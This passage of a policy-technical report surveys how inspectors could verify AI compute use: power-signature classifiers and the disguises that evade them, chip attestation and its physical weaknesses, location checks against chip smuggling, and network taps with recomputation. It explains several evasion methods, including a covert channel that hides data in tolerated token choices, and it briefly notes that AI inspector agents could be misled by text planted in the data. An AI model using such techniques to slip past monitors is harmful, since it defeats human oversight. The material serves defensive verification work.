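Two earlier studies instead taught their software to recognise training from labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp used the same type of coil and GPU, with 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. It reached 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU.

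Both sets of results were worse against some disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. Their classifier detected training at least 99% of the time under three disguises that it had not learned from, but only 48–88% of the time under the fourth, which mixed a light form of training into inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. Kimpson did not test the fourth disguise.

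Rahman and Tajdari went further by letting the evader respond to the classifier. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, they dropped the assumption that the classifier was secret and assumed that the evader had obtained it and could study how it worked. Some disguises then evaded it up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen, but only 43–87% of cases when the particular disguise was new to it.

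Their overall false-positive rate was 3.06%. At that rate, about 300 chips in the example that were not training would look as if they were at any moment, while a breach would need only 500 chips to be consequential. A Verifier could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

Kimpson's results also suggest that a classifier trained in one place may not work in another. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their recordings. The version trained on disguised runs flagged every window of permitted prefill as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one disguised run. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of this, but two inspection teams could easily differ in the same way.

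### Power puts only a loose limit on hidden work

Recognising training is a separate task from measuring how much computing took place. In principle, an electricity meter could measure the amount of computing, because every operation uses energy, but Kimpson and colleagues found that it provides only a weak limit on that amount.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the data and the chip's operating voltage, all of which the operator controls. Even with the declared number format confirmed, the cost on an A100 ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The Verifier has to allow for declared work at the top of this range. If the work actually ran at the bottom, the operator could use the difference for something else. Including uncertainty about the energy the chip uses when it isn't computing, the most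 hidden work that would fit is

hidden operations = (declared operations × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + spare overhead energy) ÷ *r*₀,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest costs of a declared operation and *r*₀ is the lowest cost of a hidden one. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free.

The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. With *r*₀ at 0.51, the difference in energy per operation allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of the chip's capacity, and the overhead allows another 0.26. The total, 1.16, exceeds the chip's full capacity because hidden work could use a faster number format. This theoretical ceiling assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the permitted energy total. The test violated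 the assumption that the energy per operation is known, and it required only control of the software.

Additional evidence lowers the limit a great deal. If the Verifier reruns the declared work and measures its energy use, the limit falls to 0.34. This works only if the Verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet confirm independently. Assuming that hidden work resembles the useful AI calculations that were measured, and ruling out the lowest idle readings, lowers the limit to 0.059.

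Even that is 5.9% of capacity, compared with the 5% that makes a breach consequential in the example. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts operations and the other chip-hours, and the bound applies to one chip. Measuring the overhead directly could reduce the 5.9% to 3%. Power readings therefore work best alongside other evidence, as Baker and colleagues intend. In their scheme, inspectors check that declared work can be reproduced, then use power readings to see whether that work accounts for the expected total.

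To find unlisted chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's power draw with the draw expected from its listed chips. The 500 extra chips in the example would add about 5% if they ran at the same load as the rest. But the expected draw depends on the workload. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which training came within about 3% of the hardware's maximum power, while inference left about 21% unused. A small error in the assumed mix of training and inference could therefore hide the 500 chips.

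### From one cable to a data centre

Designers of an end-to-end test would first have to decide where to put the sensors. A coil on every GPU gives the clearest signal, but the example would need 10,000 of them. A meter on the building's supply is much simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using one to detect the power pattern of training, which repeats about once a second in their model. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

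They also simulated eight ways to disguise a training run. The most effective varied the amount of computation in each training step and hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the monitor still caught 87% of these runs. In a small real training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. That is a substantial deterrent, but 13% of the runs went undetected, and all the power data were simulated.

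Evidence from real power grids supports the basic idea. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year-long record from the utility Dominion in which AI training produced an oscillation of about 0.40 cycles per second. Engineers at first mistook it for a grid stability fault. A similar rhythm from another source could also be mistaken for training, since Kimpson and colleagues measured one from the power controls of a single A100 without any training.

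The signal can also disappear for innocent reasons, because swings in power demand are bad for the grid. *EasyRider* proposes smoothing them with energy storage in each rack, which would weaken the signal at a building's meter but not at a sensor between the storage and the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software method that runs extra calculations on the GPUs to keep their power up during pauses, and reports that this completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw. Software smoothing is harder to get around because it would also change the current at a coil.

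Sensors need protection from tampering wherever they are placed. Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the coil, and the coil did not measure current that reached the GPU through its slot on the circuit board. A test of the whole system would include attempts to move a sensor, power a chip by another route, or replace live readings with a recording of earlier honest work. Rahman and Tajdari say their method requires that the operator cannot alter the readings at source, that a hardware key signs them, and that each message is provably new. The software that analyses the readings also needs protection. Using a coil removes the need to trust the GPU's own readings, but the coil's data must still get from the rack to the Verifier securely.

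The testers would also need time to adapt to the detector, as Rahman and Tajdari's evader did, and a realistic mixture of permitted work to hide in. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models, each with its own pattern of use, and the rule may allow some small training runs. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow to cover this variety, or whether one coil could monitor several GPUs.

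Finally, the data centre may contain several types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on nine types of Nvidia GPU. When trained on eight of them, it remained more than 99% accurate on the ninth. When trained on only one consumer GPU type, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. *Minos* (2026) found distinct power patterns for different workloads on an AMD chip, the MI300X, but nobody in that study was trying to disguise them.

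## Reports made by the chip: location, usage counts and attestation

A sensor on a power cable can show what kind of work a chip is doing, but not which chip it is, which program it is running or which country it is in. Circuits in the chip itself can supply some of that information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could report how much computing it has done, identify the chips it is connected to, or help prove its location. These reports rely on digital signatures, which let the Verifier confirm that a message came from a particular chip and that nobody has altered it.

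A valid signature does not make a message true or complete. A chip will sign the wrong number if someone has tampered with its usage counter, and even a correct number leaves out what other chips did.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity or software. To make this possible, the manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, in the chip at the factory and issues a certificate linking the chip to a matching public key. Creating the chip's signatures requires the private key, but anyone can check them with the public key.

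When the machine starts, it calculates a hash of the software it loads, a step engineers call measurement. The hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes. The Verifier then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the hash on a list of approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't pass off an old reply as a current one.

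Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab extends the method to model training. Keys in the server's main processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a temporary session key. The session key signs any code or data that the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against these signatures.

The hash shows which program the machine loaded, but not everything that program can do. If an approved inference program has a flaw that lets the operator run other code, the start-up report will look the same whether or not the operator uses the flaw.

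Attestation also covers only the work that goes through it. Petrie and Aarne point out that it makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from using other software without built-in checks. In the example data centre, the operator could supply genuine records for 9,500 chips while training on the other 500. The records would add to *V*, the confirmed chip-hours, but the Verifier would still need to account for the remaining 5% of the month's chip-hours.

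A genuine identity also doesn't show where the chip is. An operator who controls the local network could pass the Verifier's question to a chip in another building and return its answer. The signature would be valid even though the machine at the end of the cable didn't produce it, so a chip that had left the building would appear to be present.

### Whom a trusted execution environment protects

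Commercial attestation usually comes as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) describes the TEE's purpose as protecting data from compromised operating systems and untrusted cloud providers. A typical user is a bank that rents a server and worries about malicious software or a prying administrator. The cloud company could open the server and attack the chip directly, but it might lose its customers, so protection against software attacks covers most of the bank's risk.

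In compute verification, the party suspected of cheating owns the server and can work on it in a private laboratory for months. The Verifier, who needs protection from false reports, may never touch it.

Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version, Confidential Computing, was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Later that year, researchers with physical access defeated attestation on current processors, showing that a valid report does not guarantee genuine, uncompromised hardware. A product can therefore meet its maker's security claims and still fail against a Prover.

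Chips also depend on firmware, the low-level code that runs their basic functions. Secure Boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection refuses outdated versions, because an old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. If the device lacks protection against physical tampering with the signature check, an attacker with physical access can sometimes make the check pass when it should fail. The attacker can then run unsigned firmware and falsify any usage count or report that the firmware controls.

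Petrie and Aarne think the limited security of TEEs may still be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a large effort to defeat the checks. For verification between rival states, they suggest combining TEEs with other sensors, evidence of tampering and intelligence work while engineers develop hardware that both sides can trust more. TEEs would be quick to introduce, although the early version of Confidential Computing that Nvidia had released by April 2025 worked only within a single server.

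### Counting operations across many chips

A usage counter records how much work a chip has done. It might count hours of operation, or arithmetic operations using the performance counters that chips already contain. Counting arithmetic operations suits a limit on the size of a training run. It is less useful for a rule that allows only inference, because training and inference could produce the same count.

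Finding the total for a large run requires adding up the counts from thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take 116 days to reach that number. Each chip's counter would then read 10²², one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

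Let *n*ᵢ be the count on chip *i* during a run, and let *N*₀ be the number of operations already spent on the model when the run began. The model's total is then

*N* = *N*₀ + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ,

where *k* is the number of chips that took part. Leaving out *N*₀ would let an operator stay under any ceiling by stopping the run, saving the weights and starting again from zero. The saved weights therefore need to carry a signed record of their own history.

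To add up the operations in a training run, the Verifier has to know which chips took part in it. An operator could declare two separate runs on 5,000 chips each, and after 116 days each would show 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. If the two groups had been exchanging gradients, they would be a single run of 10²⁶ operations. Each reported total would then cover only half of the actual run, even though every counter was correct and every signature valid.

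To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting the data that passes between chips. The operator first declares which chips may send data to which others. A small trusted processor attached to each chip reads this list and looks up the public keys of the permitted recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval. It then creates a session key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to those recipients. A chip that isn't on the list can't read the data it receives, so it can't usefully join the run. If the processors have to ask the outside authority, the operator would have to report each cluster before starting work.

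They estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between Nvidia H100 chips would take about 3% of each chip's computing power, or the equivalent in dedicated circuits. Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

For efficiency, each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who compromises one device can read or forge data from every sender whose key that device holds. This breaks the assumption that all the trusted processors in the group are sound, and lets one compromised device corrupt the record of what several others sent. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key, which the compromised device does not have.

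Once the total is ready, the trusted processor can sign a certificate stating only that the run stayed below the ceiling, so the Verifier can learn this without seeing the model. The certificate provides no evidence about chips outside the scheme, including any the Verifier doesn't know exist.

### A trusted processor in a sealed box

The trusted processor is part of a proposal by Petrie and Aarne called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The design's two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The system is flexible because the parties can update the rules, but only if enough members of a group named in advance approve the change.

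The designers don't ask the Verifier to trust the AI chip, which is complicated and full of trade secrets. The guarantee processor can be small and simple enough for its makers to publish the design. In the strongest version, it sits on the only path for data and instructions to reach the chip, a position Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. It could then monitor everything that goes in and out without relying on knowledge of how the chip works inside.

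The inputs and outputs alone don't show how many operations took place in between. In one approach, the developer declares the calculations and the guarantee processor repeats a random part of them. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor that double-checked one unit would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

The interlock could replace the network card, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. The server's network traffic already passes through this card, and modern cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits of data a second. Because the cards are replaceable, engineers could add the interlock to existing machines. But large cloud companies have built their own networking systems around their current cards, which would be expensive to replace.

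The enclosure has to make tampering evident or, if the agreement concerns future use, disable the chip when someone tampers with it. One version has an electrically conductive mesh in its walls and derives the device's private key from the mesh's exact properties. Cutting through the wall changes the mesh and destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign reports. This design doesn't need a battery, but reconstructing the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks without other sensors. The key is also exposed to a skilled attacker while the device is using it.

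Companies already sell strong enclosures for small security processors. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US security standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken those four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. To cool it, air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls without leaving an opening for tools.

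An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design than one around each chip, but a single breach would expose many chips. The more chips an enclosure contains, the more often one will fail and need repair, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open it. They think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters most if the state has to repeat the attack 500 times.

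Most of FlexHEG was still a design in April 2025. Its designers refer to a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the chip. Some components were also on the market, such as the network cards, the enclosures for small processors, and the H100's ability to encrypt traffic to and from a single chip. Their plan lists a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips, a trustworthy guarantee processor and automated checks as future projects. Their main worked example, counting operations across many chips, would require all of these to work together.

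They wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for large new data centres, but they estimate that the most secure version would take much longer. Building it into the leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years. Newer chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones at the forefront of AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find those parts easier to disconnect.

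### Who controls the signing keys

A signature check is only as trustworthy as the list of public keys it relies on, and the chip's manufacturer normally supplies that list. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key can certify a fake chip or approve altered firmware, and the Verifier's checks will pass. Someone who stole the key or a government with power over the manufacturer could do this.

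O'Gara and colleagues note that the few companies that dominate the AI chip supply chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States. Under a treaty between the US and China, Chinese inspectors would have to accept an American company's certificates as evidence about American data centres. When China is the Prover, it might worry that the same chips contain a hidden means of spying or control.

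Petrie and Aarne propose letting each country watch the chips being made and publish its own list of keys. Outsiders could compare the lists to find any key that one party had added or changed, but this would not reveal a private key copied in the factory, because copying it would not change the public list.

One proposal for checking the guarantee processor itself is to publish its design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another is to install three processors from different manufacturers, have them run the same instructions and accept the majority result, so that a hidden flaw in one could not produce a false certificate on its own. But using more suppliers also creates more opportunities for sabotage, since any of them might build in a way to interrupt the AI chip.

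### How a signal's delay limits distance

Location checks, which are closer to use than FlexHEG's multi-chip counters, rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds and light travels at *c*, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

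*d* ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2.

The distance is divided by two because the signal travels there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China and its southern island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Each landmark defines a circle that the chip must be inside, so with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

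The limit is often loose, because signals travel more slowly in fibre-optic cable than light does in a vacuum, and they rarely take the straightest route. The chip also needs time to sign its reply, and each millisecond this takes adds 150 km to the radius. A chip that really is nearby may therefore fail to prove it if its connection is poor. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from 2024, accepts that the method is much less precise than GPS, but argues that it is precise enough for export controls and harder to fake.

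Delaying the reply only makes the circle larger. Relaying messages through a computer near the landmark does the same, because they still have to travel to the distant chip and back. An adversary therefore can't make the chip seem closer to the landmark than it is, provided that the private key exists only inside the chip. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, assumes that it does. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) questions this assumption, warning that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. A computer with a copy of the key could then answer from a permitted country while the chip worked somewhere else.

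Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, so the differences are measurable, at least among a few chips. To work for verification, the method would also have to make it very hard for an owner who has studied one chip to imitate it with another or to relay its responses.

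Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100s, so it already works on some current hardware. But it can identify the country a chip is in much more easily than the building. If the operator in the example moved 500 chips to a site 30 km away, the round trip would take only about 0.2 milliseconds longer, which is less than the normal variation on many networks. A chip's location also doesn't show whether the chip is training a model.

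### What location checks can do against smuggling

Export controls need less precision than this. Smuggling is extensive. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The introduction to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview, gives one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because the estimates start from the cases investigators have discovered.

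The fullest assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies from the chip meet all four criteria. GPS, video inspections and inventory software are among the methods that fail at least one.

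CSET concludes that a timed-reply system is affordable, though not cheap, and would help the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls. A chip that appears outside its intended location would give investigators a lead. Smugglers would also have to spend money to evade the checks, which might discourage some of them. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that how much this would deter smugglers is unknowable.

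The researchers also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This result comes from a cost model and depends on how well it represents smugglers' responses. The study still recommends inspections to follow up leads, since a suspicious reply can't show who has the chip or how it got there.

CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. Some are practical. According to R Street Institute, which opposes the plan, the study estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, and acknowledges that chips may lose their connection and that some controlled chips have no TEE to sign the reply. The study favours a firmware update because signing in software, the cheapest option, would be the least secure, and new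 hardware, the most secure option, can't help with chips that customers already own.

R Street Institute objects that giving the TEE a network connection would create a new way to attack the data it protects. Ordinary software outside the TEE could carry the messages, which would avoid a direct connection, but the TEE would still need additional code to handle outside requests, and attackers could look for flaws in that code. R Street also suggests that smugglers could place chips where the system can't tell one country from another. For example, a landmark 300 km from a border can confirm that a chip is on the near side only if the signed reply arrives within 2 milliseconds.

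The study recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. It also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS operate the servers, so that a company with an interest in selling chips doesn't control the evidence. Neither measure protects the key inside a chip from a smuggler who owns the chip.

### Products and law at the end of 2026

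The main legal proposal in the US is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the government would have to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". Options include timed replies and periodic inspections. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with the final text due in December.

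Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive or bring them back for the day. The same applies to timed replies if the owner can predict when they will be requested and moving the chips is cheap enough.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version that ruled out requiring remote off-switches or location locks. The Fund also says the software would not reveal which models a chip was training. These limits may make the law more acceptable to chip owners, but they also mean it would not verify compliance with a rule about training.

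The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the Nvidia representatives put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

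Nvidia announced its own product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system assesses location from data reported by the servers and from communication delays. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia said it would continue to check chips in person at customers' sites.

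The deployment is substantial, but the number of GPUs covered does not show how many smuggled chips the system would find. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits, which helps customers who want to show compliance. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so the useful evidence would be a chip that should be reporting but isn't. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling when Reuters asked earlier.

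## Checking results: recorded traffic, recomputation and cryptographic proofs

A Verifier can also check a chip's work without relying on any report from the chip. In a data centre that serves an AI model, requests arrive and answers leave over a network cable. With a reliable record of that traffic, the Verifier can later pick an answer and test whether the declared model produces it from the declared request. Cankaya designed a complete system around this idea in a June 2026 working paper. The system has not been built yet, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that other engineers would point out its mistakes.

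### One request through the MIRI design

Suppose a customer asks a model in the example data centre to summarise a contract. The request enters a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips connected to the outside only by one monitored link. The model writes the summary, which leaves over the same link.

A network tap on the link copies the passing traffic. It calculates a hash, which acts as a fingerprint, for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The hashes don't reveal the contract, but they stop the operator from later swapping the recorded traffic for something more innocent, because the replacement would not match. The tap does not identify where a request begins, or whether the packets hold a summary, a file or an engineer's login. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to be fixed and simple so that a hacker has very little to attack.

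The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, and both sides store what they receive. The Prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which would expose a tap that sends anything else. A tap could still hide data in the timing or wavelength of its light, so a Prover device converts the signal to electricity and back into light. Another splitter returns this new signal to the Verifier's equipment, which checks that the Prover forwarded every hash unchanged.

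The Prover keeps the full traffic and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request. The manifest lets the Verifier ask for a whole request instead of an arbitrary slice of data. The Verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a later step checks it.

Most requests involve no further steps. But the Verifier can pick a random sample at any time, and the Prover cannot know in advance which records it will have to produce. The Verifier sends the chosen hashes into a sealed evaluation room in the Prover's building over a one-way link, which keeps the Prover's data from flowing back out. The Prover then supplies the traffic behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the work. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the Prover fails the check outright.

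The room contains at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster pieces the request together, compares it with the manifest and runs it again. A simple, trusted controller gives the request to a faster AI machine but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged machine can't return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

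Software then checks the work against the rule. Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" to spot when an approved model is being used for a forbidden purpose. These agents would have to resist any text that the Prover had planted in the data to mislead them.

The clusters compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. This prevents the Verifier's cluster from leaking the contract, and the Prover's cluster from clearing a violation on its own. If the clusters find no problem, the message need contain only the hashes they checked. An investigation follows if the clusters disagree or if the rerun gives a different answer, since the Prover may have misdescribed the work or the equipment may have failed.

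Storing evidence first and judging it later also lets the Verifier recheck old records with newer software, so a cheater has to fool software written after the evidence was stored.

### What exists and what the paper leaves out

Network taps are an established technology. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and that telecoms companies use taps for lawful interception. Compute verification is harder because a Prover could hide data in the packets' headers or in the gaps between packets. Cankaya therefore pairs the taps with "active wardens", devices that remove such signals. Researchers at Rice University have built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has built one with the fixed circuits that Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

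Secure installation is the largest omission, and Cankaya lists how to install and power the taps as an open question. An operator with access to the cabling during construction might leave a second route around the tap. That would break the assumption that all the pod's traffic passes through the tap, even though every hash would still be genuine.

Cankaya leaves out the steps of an investigation and how to make the computers in the evaluation room different enough that they don't share a weakness. The paper also doesn't settle where the Verifier's end of the link should be.

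The design is better suited to monitoring inference than training. Requests and answers are small and cross a pod's outer link, but the gradients in a training run travel over much faster internal links. To monitor permitted training, inspectors would have to tap the boundary of a much larger group of chips, possibly the whole cluster, or tap the internal links. Amodo is studying whether simple optical splitters can work at those speeds.

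### How many checks are enough

Suppose the records contain *k* prohibited items, such as requests to an unapproved model, and the Verifier checks each item independently with probability *s*. The chance of missing all of them is (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

Random checks are much better at finding a repeated violation than a rare one. If the Verifier checks a random 0.5% of items and 1,000 are prohibited, the chance of checking at least one prohibited item is about 99.3%. With only ten prohibited items, it falls to 4.9%.

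A consequential breach using inference would involve many requests. Cankaya's calculations use a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, or about 3,500 per GPU-hour. At that rate, 360,000 chip-hours of forbidden inference would be nearly 1.3 billion requests, out of about 25 billion in the month. About one request in 20 would be forbidden, so checking 90 requests at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

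The number of checks needed depends on the share of forbidden requests they are meant to detect and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 checks that found nothing forbidden would rule out a forbidden share above 0.1% with 95% confidence, whether the chips had handled a million requests or a trillion.

The formula assumes a check always recognises a prohibited item. If the check recognises one with probability *q*, *s* × *q* replaces *s*. In the case with 1,000 prohibited items, a check that recognised only one in ten would reduce the chance of detection from 99.3% to about 39%.

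It also counts only items that the tap recorded. If all 1,000 prohibited items stay off the monitored link, *k* is zero and the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *s*)⁰ = 0,

whatever the value of *s*. Even checking every stored record would find nothing. This matters most for hidden training, because chips inside a pod can exchange gradients without sending anything through the tap. The finished weights would be on record if they left over the monitored link, but not if someone carried them out on a drive. That last route requires physical access to the pod and a way past the guards, and it breaks the assumption that every result crosses the tap.

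### Why a rerun may not match

Recomputing an honest answer can give a different result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a model can answer the same question differently at a setting called temperature 0, even when people run it on their own hardware. In theory this setting should make answers repeatable, because the model always picks the most probable next token. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that the same model, prompt and software also give different outputs on different types of GPU.

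The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 does the same. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and a GPU splits them into groups that it can calculate at the same time. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together in a batch. Different groupings can give slightly different results, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Each token influences those that follow, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

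Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the Prover records what determined the order of the additions: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this record, a machine with a different type of chip can reproduce the original order. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with an emulator that is not yet optimised for speed.

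The alternative is to accept answers that are close enough. Cankaya cites DiFR, a statistical method that processes the whole recorded answer at once, as a model does with a prompt. This takes less compute than generating the answer again token by token. DiFR can also detect whether the operator ran a model in a less precise number format than declared. But a check that tolerates small differences gives the operator some freedom in what it sends.

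### How a tolerated mismatch can carry data

If the checker would accept either of two tokens at some point in an answer, an operator who controls the serving software can choose between them to send one bit of information to anyone who knows the code. The customer still gets a sensible answer. This attack violates the assumption that the declared calculation determines the output, and it turns approved traffic into a covert channel, a way to move information past a monitor undetected.

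Small choices in the output can carry a lot of hidden data at the scale of a data centre. If 1% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer allow a free choice between two options, the answer can carry ten hidden bits. At the rate in Cankaya's fleet, the 10,000 chips in the example would produce 850 million answers a day, which could carry about 1.1 gigabytes. Over a month that comes to 32 gigabytes, enough to hold a model with 16 billion weights at two bytes each. The 1% is an illustrative assumption, and the operator would need an accomplice to collect all the answers.

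Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study the same channel for a different purpose, which is to stop a thief from stealing a model's weights through its answers. Companies can limit other uploads from their servers, but they can't easily restrict the text customers pay for, which amounts to around a terabyte a day.

The defence relies on the random seed, the starting value for the random choices a model makes when it isn't just picking the most probable token. Many continuations can look reasonable, but a checker who has the seed can work out which token the model should have chosen. Replacing the answer with pieces of the weights would then look extremely suspicious. Inspectors would also need the seed, and would have to stop the operator from choosing one because of the message it produces.

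A Verifier can narrow the channel further by measuring how often honest machines disagree. If they normally disagree on 0.1% of tokens, a modest number of checks will expose an operator who changes 1%. The remaining risk comes from changes that are no more frequent than ordinary rounding errors.

### Putting a limit on unexplained output

Since some mismatch may be unavoidable, a Verifier could measure how much information the mismatch leaves unexplained, not just whether an answer passes. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a system based on this measure. The Prover's computers are isolated, and all their traffic passes through the Verifier's device, which records fingerprints of the encrypted data. The Verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the Prover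 must then show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

The better the prediction, the less room there is for hidden results. Information theory gives a standard way to count this. If the permitted calculation assigns probability *p* to the token that the chips actually sent, the token contains

−log₂ *p*

bits that the calculation doesn't explain. A certain token contains none, a token with a probability of one-half contains one bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 contains ten. Adding these up over a random sample gives an estimate of how much undeclared information could be leaving the cluster.

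With this approach, the Verifier doesn't have to classify every mismatch as a fault or a violation. It can accept some rounding errors as long as their total stays below an agreed limit.

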